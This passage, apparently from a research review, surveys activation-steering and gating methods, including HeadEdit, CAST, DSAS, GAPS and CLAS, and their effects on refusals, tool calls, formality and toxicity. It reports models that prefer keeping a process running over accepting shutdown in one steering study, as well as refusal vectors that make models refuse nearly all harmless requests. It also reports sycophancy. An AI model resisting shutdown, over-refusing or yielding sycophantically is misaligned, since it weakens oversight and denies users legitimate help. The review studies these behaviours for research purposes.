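Another way to protect the text is to run the detector on a separate model. Detectors trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they scored another model's text. They also did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Both results suggest a detector relies heavily on factual information stored in the model it runs on, and less on signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text.

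Obeso and colleagues also used the penalised detector to make models abstain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The software stops the answer and substitutes "I don't know" as soon as any token's score exceeds a threshold. Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised accuracy on the remaining answers, so the detector was better at choosing which answers to withhold than steering was on Gemma 3. But a meaningful reduction in invented answers also removed about half of the correct ones, which would leave about 12 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 24. The researchers consider this impractical for real products.

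Because the method focuses on entities, it also misses some false claims about real ones. A sentence can name a real senator and a real treaty but misstate how the senator voted. The labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't reliably target them.

### Correcting a decision at the last layer

A certainty adapter reports a problem and leaves other software to act on it. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model's decision directly, just before the model picks the first token of its response. The paper tests this on unnecessary refusals, unnecessary tool calls, and sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disputes it.

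For tool calls, the method works as follows:

1. Find tasks where the model calls a tool although it can answer correctly without one. Pair the unnecessary call with the model's correct direct answer.
2. For each pair, summarise the final-layer activations over each response and take the difference. Subtract the average difference, then find up to eight directions along which the remaining differences vary most. These directions are the columns of a matrix V.
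3. For a new prompt, compute the coordinates Vᵀh, which say how far the final activation h extends along each direction. Replace h with h′ = h − αV(Vᵀh) before the unembedding.

With α = 1, this is projection steering with up to eight directions instead of one, and with α = 2 it reverses the components along those directions instead of removing them. If U is the unembedding matrix, the token scores change from Uh to Uh − α(UV)(Vᵀh). The change has the same form as a LoRA with A = Vᵀ and B = −αUV, but the directions come from a matrix decomposition instead of training.

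Subtracting the average difference discards the direction that steering methods usually keep. For tool calls on Llama-3.2-3B, the eight directions captured only 43% of the squared length of the average difference. Making the average difference one of the eight directions raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.8% at the same strength.

In the tool test, a task counts as needing a tool if the unedited model gets it wrong without one. The reported rates imply the following changes per 100 tasks.

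| Model | Correct tool decisions | Unnecessary calls avoided | Needed calls lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 to 66.1 | 19.7 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 to 67.0 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 to 54.9 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

Accuracy counts both errors equally, but an unnecessary call usually wastes only a little time, while a lost call probably produces a wrong answer. Qwen's 9-point improvement would therefore make many products worse. The results on refusals are better. The edited Qwen answered 72.2% of harmless requests, up from 57.3%, while its refusal rate on unsafe ones stayed at 70.5%.

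He and colleagues then asked whether the model already had the information it needed to decide correctly. They trained linear probes on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether a task needed a tool. The AUROC was 0.939 with the full activation, 0.810 with the eight coordinates and 0.711 with eight random directions. They grouped the unedited model's errors by whether these probes had been right:

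| Probe predictions | Errors repaired by the edit |
|---|---|
| Both probes right | 56.8% |
| Only the full-activation probe right | 36.9% |
| Both probes wrong | 16.0% |

The researchers conclude that the final activation often contains the right decision, but the unembedding fails to turn it into the right output. The repair rates only partly support this. The eight-coordinate probe and the edit are both linear functions of the same eight numbers, so we should expect some relation between them.

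The probes did not help control the edit. A simpler system might work better, with software using the full-activation probe as a gate that hides the tools whenever the model is likely to answer correctly without them. An AUROC of 0.939 implies that some threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least 82%, whereas the edited models' decisions had balanced accuracies of 59 to 64%. The comparison did not include this gated system.

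It does include a trained LoRA, which learned from the same pairs to prefer the better response. The LoRA resisted sycophancy better on all three models, while HeadEdit made better tool decisions on all three. On refusals, the LoRA was better only on Gemma. On Llama, it made the model answer nearly every harmless request but also raised the share of unsafe requests answered from 31.8% to 58.5%. HeadEdit left that share unchanged, but its sycophancy edit lowered Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.2 points.

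### When training turns an added signal down

A retrofit can also give a model new information and have it learn during training how much of it to use. Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *The Gate Always Closes*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. They computed how the regions of an image relate to each other, such as which region contains another, and supplied these relations as four extra tokens or as adjustments to the attention weights. One learned number scales this signal. The researchers call that number a gate, although it is the same for every input.

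Training kept the gate near zero in all 15 runs on Qwen2-VL-7B and all three on InternVL3-8B. The researchers also describe the gates in the five LLaVA-1.5-7B designs as closed after training, but two of these still let through more than 40% of the signal. A gate's setting is therefore poor evidence of whether the model uses the signal, and the team also measured the effect of removing it.

In most designs, setting the signal to zero changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. In one design, however, the extra tokens' vectors were 36 times as long as those of ordinary text tokens. The model's first normalisation step rescales its inputs, so even a tiny amount of this signal had a large effect, and it lowered accuracy. With the gate at 0.005, accuracy on questions about how objects relate was 44.0%, compared with 50.7% when the extra tokens were zero and 54.3% when they were absent.

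Attention weights were equally misleading. In one design, the extra tokens received about 40 times the attention expected by chance. They received 38 times the chance level when they contained only zeros, but only twice that level when the signal was at full strength. Attention Tracker's success at detecting prompt injections doesn't conflict with this, because Gupta and Tembey tested its scores against what the models did.

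Farazi and colleagues' explanation depends on the signal coming from the image alone. When training compares a correct caption with a wrong one, it adds the same signal to both, so most of the effect on the comparison cancels out and the gate gets almost no information about which way to move. A certainty or priority score computed from a conversation changes with the text, so this explanation doesn't apply to it directly. The researchers tested no text-only models and describe any extension to other adapters as a conjecture. Their test is easier to apply to other adapters. A developer can run the finished system on real inputs with the added signal present, set to zero and removed entirely, and compare the answers.

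## Register: making a model's language more formal or informal

Register covers word choice, grammar, forms of address and tone. "I would be grateful for a reply" and "hit me back when you can" make the same request in different registers. A bank may want its chatbot to sound professional, while a language tutor may want one that chats like a friend. How formal a text is is a matter of judgement, whereas a program can check whether an answer is in JSON and an examiner can check whether it is correct.

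Labels for register are unreliable because register tends to vary with other properties of a text. Informal text is often less polite, but "Submit the form by noon" is formal and curt, while "hey, could you send the form? thanks a million!" is informal and polite. Informal text also tends to contain more slang, which is vocabulary that marks membership of a group and soon goes out of date, but register includes sentence structure as well. People also write more formally about tax law than about parties. A vector built from formal and informal texts may therefore pick up politeness, slang or topic. Human raters also disagree about formality. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) reports that two people's formality ratings of the same short texts had a correlation of 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew.

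### Features that respond to slang in three languages

Kialy and colleagues asked whether Gemma-2-9B-IT represents informality in the same way across languages. They collected 8,621 examples of 130 English, 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian terms that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "there was a big fire in London" and in "That movie was straight fire". Because the same terms appear in both the literal and the slang examples, a feature can't separate the two just by detecting rare vocabulary.

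A sparse autoencoder converted the activation at each of these words into 131,072 feature values. For every feature in every language, the researchers computed

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

One feature at layer 20, for example, was active on 40.7% of English slang uses and 1.0% of literal ones. The figures were 43.0% and 1.0% in Russian, and 13.4% and 0.3% in Hebrew. The researchers then listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Ten features appeared in all three lists at layer 20, and nine at layer 9. At each layer, about 210 features appeared in only one list, so most of the signal is specific to one language.

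The team shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times to see how much overlap chance would produce. The three feature lists then shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. The real overlap is clearly not a coincidence, but as with the shuffled labels in the instruction-priority study, the test can't show what the shared features respond to. The Hebrew and Russian word lists both contain words for "fire" and "bomb" that speakers use as praise, so a feature that detects praise, or this particular metaphor, could appear in all three feature lists. The two strongest shared features make words like "coolest", "awesome" and "dope" more likely, and these words are approving as well as informal.

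The control for vocabulary is also incomplete. Δ pools all the words in a language, so a feature that merely detects one word will score well if that word is nearly always slang in the collection. Kialy and colleagues accept that register can't be cleanly separated from topic and emotion, and describe the features as strongly associated with informal register.

The shared features point in somewhat similar directions. At layer 20, their average cosine with each other was 0.15, while their cosines with random features had a typical size of 0.02. But a cosine of 0.15 means an angle of about 81°, so the shared features form a loose cluster rather than a single direction.

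### Steering languages that weren't used to find the features

The researchers averaged the directions of the ten shared features, scaled the result to length 1, and added it at layer 20 while Gemma completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages. Steering strengths ranged from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal), and GPT-4o-mini rated each completion's formality from 0 to 1. Given the opening "Yo, that party was", Gemma continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" under formal steering and "LIT last night!" under informal steering.

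Six of the languages were not used to find the features: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. Their average formality fell from 0.548 at the formal end of the steering range to 0.245 at the informal end, and most of the change came from informal steering. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, close to the range of −0.40 to −0.51 in the three original languages.

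Random features had no such effect in a separate test at strengths of −150, 0 and 150. The shared features lowered English formality from 0.615 to 0.165, while vectors made from random features left it between 0.42 and 0.44. Kialy and colleagues describe the random completions as coherent, so the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given little broken text. The test therefore can't show that GPT-4o-mini wasn't mistaking broken text for informal text, although they also take it as evidence of that. This gap matters less for the main results, because the model's text stayed about as predictable as usual up to a strength of 100.

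About 10% of completions switched to another language, mostly English. Completions in Hebrew, Russian and Japanese stayed in the right language more than 95% of the time, and those in the other languages more than 80%. Switches were more common with informal steering, so a developer who uses the vector only to make answers casual can expect a rate above 10%. The formality correlations include the switched completions, so part of the measured effect may come from English slang in answers that should have been in Thai or Georgian.

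The evidence for transfer is strongest in German, the only one of the six unseen languages in which a person checked the scores. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with that person's at 0.80. In the original languages, the correlation was 0.77 for English but only 0.47 for Hebrew and 0.37 for Russian, based on 30 completions each.

The ten shared features may not be necessary. The researchers also steered each original language with features shared by the other two, after removing any that ranked in the target language's own top 20. When they steered Hebrew with features shared by English and Russian, the correlation between steering strength and formality was −0.77, compared with −0.40 for the ten shared features. The gap may be misleading because correlations depend on the strengths tested, but informality is evidently not confined to those ten features.

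### What readers notice

A judge model may detect changes that people would miss. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 native English speakers to rate text steered toward six emotions. The results apply to formality only by analogy.

For each emotion, the team at the German Aerospace Center averaged a model's activations over Reddit comments that express it and subtracted the average for the other categories. They added the resulting vectors to every layer of a Llama 3 8B variant at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant rated 48 answers to one of 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a family's day in the 1980s. They scored each answer from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The table gives average ratings for three target emotions, each followed by the comprehensibility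 rating for the same answers.

| Strength | Anger | Comp. | Disgust | Comp. | Fear | Comp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Joy and sadness also increased, but surprise didn't. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which leaves the text almost as clear as before. But readers noticed little emotion at that strength, and disgust and fear rose fastest between 0.15 and 0.25. A developer who wants an obvious change of style would have to accept some loss of clarity, which differs between styles.

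Steering towards anger also raised perceived disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, nearly as much as it raised anger. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, but the vector also changed what the model said. In the unsteered output, a family in the 1980s wakes to bacon and toast, while at an anger strength of 0.2 the parents can't afford new clothes for their children. A formality vector with the same problem could alter the substance of a legal or medical answer, so evaluations of formality vectors should also check the facts.

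Across the eight strengths, an emotion classifier's average scores correlated closely with average human ratings for disgust, fear and sadness (at least 0.97 each), less closely for joy (0.81) and anger (0.76), and weakly for surprise (0.16). The mean correlation was 0.776. The abstract describes this mean as agreement about text quality, but the calculation uses the emotion ratings. On the text's clarity, the team reports only that human ratings and the model's own ratings began to fall at about the same strength.

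These correlations overstate the agreement on any one text, because each compares eight averages and averaging removes most disagreement. Individual readers agreed only modestly, with a reliability between 0.24 and 0.43 out of 1 for every emotion except surprise. Averages over ten readers were much more reliable, at 0.71 to 0.87. The classifier can therefore show that a vector works in general, but it is less reliable for predicting how one reader will interpret one answer. It also did poorly on anger, giving the angriest texts only about 0.2 out of 1.

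### Changing the strength at every token

Because strong steering damages text, an earlier study tried to control it automatically. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B towards different languages, levels of safety and degrees of formality. When they steered only the first token, the effect usually faded, while steering at a fixed strength throughout the answer often made the text ungrammatical. Once an answer has begun informally, its earlier words already make informal ones more likely, so further steering may do little except introduce errors.

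Their method, dynamic activation composition, therefore chooses a new strength before each token:

1. Run the model once without steering and once with a strength of 2.
2. In each run, keep only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.5. Pool the two sets of tokens and rescale each run's probabilities so that they add up to 1. Call the unsteered probabilities p and the steered ones q.
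3. Set the strength to α = min(KL, 2), where KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over the pooled tokens t.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose only "want" and "wanna" remain, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without steering and 0.2 and 0.8 with it. KL is then 1.15, so steering is fairly strong. Later in an informal answer, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.7 without steering and still 0.2 and 0.8 with it. KL is then only 0.03, and steering almost stops. In the experiments, steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens.

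In one example, the model received the sentence "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you." The table shows how its answer began when Scalena and colleagues steered it towards formality. The drawback is a rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The text here is a reference answer that the unsteered model wrote after seeing four examples of formal rewriting: "Inquire as to whether they would care to accompany you."

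| Steering | Start of the answer | Perplexity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.5 | "I would be pleased to inquire as to whether they have" | 20.2 |
| Fixed, 1 | "I would suggest that you approach the individuals in question" | 36.8 |
| Fixed, 4 | "Upon having having having having" | 1,750.8 |
| Dynamic | "It is not within the purview of this text" | 21.9 |

The dynamic method avoided the collapse seen at high strengths, but a fixed strength of 0.5 scored slightly better on fluency and produced a more helpful answer. The dynamic method's main advantage is that nobody has to find the right strength for each property first. The fluency measure is imperfect because it penalises well-written answers that differ from the reference.

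KL measures how much steering would change the next token, whatever the reason. If a strength of 2 would make the text incoherent, KL would be large and the rule would set a high strength. The method also runs the model twice for every token to choose the strength, which removes much of the efficiency advantage of a retrofit.

### Would a gate help?

A gate for register could have at least two uses. To match the user's formality, a probe would score the user's message for informality, and the software would add an informal steering vector while the model answers if the score passed a threshold. To keep a professional tone, a probe would score the model's own text as it writes, and the software would steer towards formal language only when the answer became too casual.

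The first gate could misfire when a user writes casually about a death in the family, or pastes in a chat full of slang and asks for a summary. The probe would have to exclude pasted text, and its score should not affect whose instructions the model follows, since anyone can imitate a style.

Kialy and colleagues' features give some idea of how well a simple probe might work. The most precise of the features they highlight caught 24.0% of slang tokens, and 96.6% of the tokens it flagged were slang. But about 41% of the tokens in that test were slang. If only 5% had been slang, with the same error rates, only about 69% of the flagged tokens would have been slang. The feature would also miss most informal messages that use no slang.

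Neither kind of gate appears to have a published test, though one may exist. The closest work is *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), in which a small trained component at each layer computes the steering strength from the current activation, α = w·h + b. The developer chooses the target register in advance, so the component adjusts the steering strength but can't select formal or informal language to suit the user.

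The same study compares steering with prompting. Nine open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters were prompted to respond either "formally, using precise and professional language" or "informally, in a relaxed, conversational way". The formality vectors came from English text only, but the test questions were in nine languages. Each score combines the answer's register with its relevance, and 100% is best.

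| Target register | Prompt | Fixed steering | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Informal | 41.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |

All three methods are nearly perfect at formal language, but this is probably weak evidence that any of them works. Scalena and colleagues found that Mistral 7B already writes formally by default, and if the other models do too, they would all have scored well without any intervention. Informal language is the harder test, and the learned gates did much worse on it than the prompt did, possibly because they were trained to predict example answers, in which many tokens have nothing to do with register.

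Fixed steering beat the prompt by 6.6 points on average, but the prompt did better on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 16.3% against 10.5% for fixed steering and 5.4% for the learned gates. The scoring may understate how well all three methods work, because Gurgurov and colleagues told the judge to rate formality and politeness together. An answer in casual language could lose points for being polite.

Prompts with examples can fail as well. When Scalena and colleagues used examples to prompt Mistral 7B for informal text in another language, its output was usually in the examples' language but not informal. Steering produced text that was both informal and in the right language. These are all small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such requests better. Neither Kialy and colleagues nor Diallo and colleagues compared their vectors with a prompt. That comparison would be easy to run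 for a gate that matches the user's formality, since a developer can put "match the user's level of formality" in the system prompt.

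## Gates that switch steering on only for some inputs

A developer who wants every answer to be casual can apply a vector for casual text to every input, but a refusal vector can't be used this way because a model should refuse only some requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) added a refusal vector to Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a small chat model, on every input. The model then refused 100% of harmful requests, up from 46%, but it also refused 96% of harmless ones, up from 0%. When a user asked for two countries that use the euro, the steered model said it could not provide the information.

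Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds the steering vector only when a prompt passes a check. With CAST, the same model did answer the question about the euro, although its list of countries began with the European Union, which is not a country.

### How CAST works

CAST uses a behaviour vector v, which changes what the model does, and a condition vector c, which determines when to apply v.

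To find v, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca collection with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), making 10,000 contrasting pairs. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each opening, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component, the direction along which the examples vary most.

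The condition vector is calculated the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless Alpaca instructions, but with the average taken over all the tokens of each prompt. A language model wrote the harmful prompts to cover 45 categories of harm. Unlike a difference of class means, a principal component is calculated without the labels, so it gives the intended direction only if the two groups differ more along that direction than the prompts vary for other reasons.

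To check a new prompt, the software projects its activation h onto c and computes the cosine between h and the projection:

s = cos(h, p), with p = ((c·h)/(c·c)) c

Since p lies along c, s is the size of the cosine between h and c, without its sign. (In practice, the software first applies the tanh function to each entry of p, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1.)

A program then tries checking s at different layers in the first half of the model, with different thresholds θ, and with steering starting either above θ or below it. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. This score is high only if the gate flags most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. The researchers chose the layers and strength for v by hand.

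Suppose that c = (1, 0), θ = 0.5, and steering starts when s is above θ. Three prompts have these activations at the chosen layer:

| Prompt | h | Projection | s | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 0.60 | On |
| B | (1.4, 4.8) | (1.4, 0) | 0.28 | Off |
| C | (−3, 4) | (−3, 0) | 0.60 | On |

If v = (0, 1), the strength is 1.7, and a later layer has the activation (2, 1), then steering changes that activation to (2, 2.7) for prompt A. It leaves the activation unchanged for prompt B. Prompt C is on the opposite side from A, and a linear probe with weights c would give it the lowest score of the three, but CAST treats A and C alike because s has no sign.

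This also helps explain an odd setting for Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its gate switches on when the similarity to the "harmful" vector is below 0.048, so harmful prompts match that vector less well than harmless ones. The researchers subtracted the mean activation when computing c, but the check uses h with the mean still included. If most prompts have a negative component along c, a harmful prompt can move towards c and end up with a smaller s.

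The check happens once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt passes, the software adds v at the chosen layers for every token the model then writes. The check therefore adds almost no computation, but it can't switch steering on if an answer becomes harmful halfway through.

### Refusal rates

The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and 500 new harmless instructions from Alpaca. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless instructions it refused.

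| Model | No steering | Always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
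| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought several models with weak safety training close to those rates without changing their weights.

These rates combine the gate's errors with the vector's. If Hermes refused prompts at its unsteered rate when the gate stayed off, the gate must have switched on for about 81% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

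The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the gate may partly detect which collection a prompt came from. An Alpaca instruction such as "Create two questions related to computer networking" has little in common with a request for an insult. A harder test would include harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The refusal counts are also imprecise, because the software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any word from a list that includes "illegal", "violence" and "harmful". These words can easily appear in an answer that complies with a harmful request.

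A further experiment controlled the wording better by having GPT-4o rewrite ordinary instructions to fit five topics with a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" or "Write three aspects of copyright law". Lee and colleagues made a condition vector for each topic and combined them into rules, such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal advice. They could also reverse a check so that a model answered only health questions and refused everything else. Reversing a check worked better for topics that differ more from the others, and for most topics it beat a prompt with the same rule. Rules that added refusals for some topics and removed them for others tended to interfere.

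### How CAST did as a baseline

CAST depends heavily on its settings. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr's check for harmful prompts. In Hermes, the gate switches on above the threshold for health questions and below it for legal ones. Every new model therefore needs its own search for settings, and later papers suggest that this search often goes wrong.

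In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied CAST to six models and five topics, using the prompts from the original CAST paper. The table shows refusal rates for crime, again with harmful prompts first.

| Model | No steering | Always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2 / 1.2 | 84.6 / 25.0 | 81.8 / 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 / 1.4 | 65.4 / 48.6 | 65.4 / 48.6 |
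| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4 / 0.6 | 75.2 / 47.2 | 41.2 / 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.6 / 0.8 | 87.2 / 49.6 | 79.4 / 19.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8 / 0.4 | 86.0 / 22.2 | 77.0 / 3.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.8 / 1.4 | 90.2 / 68.0 | 78.4 / 19.4 |

CAST worked well on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On Llama-3.2-1B, its refusal rates equal those of constant steering, so the gate was probably on for every prompt. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gate missed most harmful prompts. These results come from a paper that proposes a rival method, and its authors had less reason to tune CAST carefully. The rival method edits under 5% of the model's weights and needs no gate. With it, Gemma-3-4B refused 90.8% of the harmful crime prompts and 2.8% of the harmless ones.

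The original CAST paper includes no tests of general ability. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) report such tests in *Don't Lose Focus*, using Llama-3.1-8B steered towards truthfulness, power-seeking and two other behaviours. They average the ability scores over the four steering tasks. Their own method, SKOP, steers inside the attention heads and removes the parts of each steering vector that would draw attention away from important tokens.

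| Method | TruthfulQA | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Science (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Constant steering | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| CAST | 58.2 | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

If CAST's gate had stayed off for school mathematics problems, the GSM8K score would have stayed at 75.2. If the model did as badly on the steered problems as it did under constant steering, the gate must have been on for about 55% of all the problems. Refusal suits CAST because harmful requests form a fairly recognisable group. It is harder to say which inputs should switch on a truthfulness vector, since almost any question can be answered falsely.

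### Scaling the strength and selecting entries

A gate that is fully on or off treats a prompt just above the threshold very differently from one just below it. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by multiplying the steering vector by a probe's score p:

h′ = h + αpv

An input with a score of 0.3 gets 30% of the full strength.

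Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, compared DSAS with a version of CAST that checks the activation again at every token. They tested how well each method reduced toxic text and, separately, mentions of concepts such as "football". Both methods did better than constant steering, and each scored better than the other in two of the four combinations of model and task.

GAPS itself adds a gate for each entry of the activation, on top of either method. The software steers an entry only if it passes two tests:

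1. The entry's values separate toxic from harmless examples better than chance. The paper requires an AUROC at least seven standard errors away from 0.5. With 700 examples in each class, this means below 0.39 or above 0.61.
2. The entry's current value is more probable among toxic examples than among harmless ones, according to a bell curve fitted to each class. If an entry averages 3 in toxic text and 1 in harmless text, with equal spread, the software steers it at 2.5 and leaves it alone at 1.5.

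The first test is less strict than it sounds. The toxicity experiment used 5,000 examples in each class, so an AUROC of about 0.54 was enough to pass. Most of the benefit came from the second test.

For every method, the researchers tried a range of strengths and kept the one with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered the probability of the correct answer on MMLU by at most 3%. The last two columns are for Gemma-3 4B.

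| Method | Toxic text, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic text, Qwen-3 1.7B | Perplexity | MMLU probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 15.88 | 0.570 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 15.70 | 0.569 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 16.54 | 0.569 |

On Gemma, 0.48% means that 24 of 5,000 continuations were toxic, compared with 176 for DSAS alone. This is the paper's most favourable result, and Fereidouni and colleagues used the same combination of model, task and method to choose the cut-off of seven standard errors, although every cut-off they tried gave 0.70% or less. The gains on concept removal were smaller. On Qwen, adding GAPS to CAST reduced mentions of the target concepts from 67% to 61% of the unsteered rate.

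It is a little surprising that this works if the model represents properties as directions rather than single entries. Switching entries off individually also changes the direction of the edit from token to token, so EleutherAI's guarantee for the difference of class means no longer applies.

### Gates that learn to work together

A developer may want an answer that is both in Arabic and funny, but two constant vectors often interfere when added together. The learned gates in the previous section's formality test come from contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), a method by Hsu and colleagues. Gurgurov and colleagues extended CLAS to combine a language with one or two behaviours.

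For a property with direction d, the edit at each layer is:

h′ = h + (w·h + b)d

The strength can be negative, so a gate can also steer the model away from its property. Training adjusts only w and b to make example answers more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the best constant strength. Without that penalty, results were much worse. To combine vectors, the researchers continue training all the gates together while every vector is active, because each vector changes the activations that the other gates use as input.

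The experiments covered 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour on nine models. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for language, behaviour and relevance, so one low rating lowers it sharply; for example, ratings of 90, 90 and 30 give 54. Constant vectors averaged 49.6%, gates trained separately 64.8%, a prompt 72.4%, and gates trained together 82.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, gates trained together were more active at the same time but more often had opposite signs, so they seem to compensate for each other's side effects.

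The gates also reduced general ability less than constant vectors did. On four knowledge and reasoning tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 41.6% with two constant vectors and 63.9% with two jointly trained gates. A loss of nearly 7 points is still substantial for a method meant to change only language and style.

The comparison doesn't include CAST, which solves a different problem because it decides whether to apply a vector at all. CLAS is also close to an adapter, since its term (w·h)d has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA with B fixed. Some of CLAS's advantage over constant vectors may come from training on example answers, and the five methods it is compared with don't include a LoRA trained on the same examples.

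### Choosing the smallest step that works

All the methods so far apply an edit without checking what it does to the answer. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, adds such a check. The model reads a scenario in which someone is about to shut down a process, and chooses between an answer that accepts the shutdown (STOP) and one that keeps the process running (KEEP). The procedure has three steps:

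1. A classifier scores the model's activations for signs that the prompt is about a shutdown. If the score is below 0.45, nothing happens.
2. If the model already prefers STOP, its answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the software tries edits of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's length. It keeps the smallest one that changes the answer to STOP without moving much probability to tokens other than the two options. If none works, it keeps the original answer.

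The steering direction comes from gradients, which measure how a small change in each entry of the activation affects how likely the model is to output KEEP rather than STOP. The procedure runs its compute-heavy step only on inputs flagged by a detector that uses less compute, as does the two-stage system that Anthropic runs on live Claude traffic.

Steering rarely changed the model's choice. The detector caught 72 of 96 held-out shutdown scenarios. Each scenario appeared twice, with the options in either order, and the model preferred KEEP in 84 of the presentations that the detector caught. Steering changed the choice in two of those 84. In both, the model had already chosen STOP when the options were in the opposite order, so it had no firm preference for KEEP.

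None of the 192 presentations of the 96 unrelated tasks changed. But the detector wrongly flagged only eight of those tasks, so at most 16 presentations could have reached the steering step. The tasks also have no STOP option, so it is unclear how an edit could have passed the check. Davaripour notes that a fair comparison would give another method the same number of attempts, but the study doesn't compare the method with CAST or constant steering in this way. A simpler alternative would be for the software to select STOP itself once the detector fires, since the software must already identify which option means STOP.

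### Which gates met unfamiliar inputs

The original CAST paper tested one kind of unfamiliar input. With a gate that allowed only one topic, the model refused most requests about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which were in the gate's training data. This test was easier than it sounds, because the gate only had to detect that the requests were not about the permitted topic. The paper doesn't test whether a gate for harmful prompts detects new kinds of harm. For unfamiliar harmless inputs, the best evidence is Luo and colleagues' mathematics result, in which the gate seems to have failed often.

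For DSAS and GAPS, the toxic test prompts were new but came from the same dataset as the training examples. The harmless test text came from new sources, Wikipedia and MMLU, and steering did little damage to the model's performance on it. But the researchers chose steering strengths that kept this damage small, so these results don't show how often the gates switched steering on when they shouldn't have.

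The jointly trained CLAS gates also worked in six languages absent from their training, including Hindi and Czech. The behaviours were the same as in training, so this doesn't test whether the gates work on new kinds of request.

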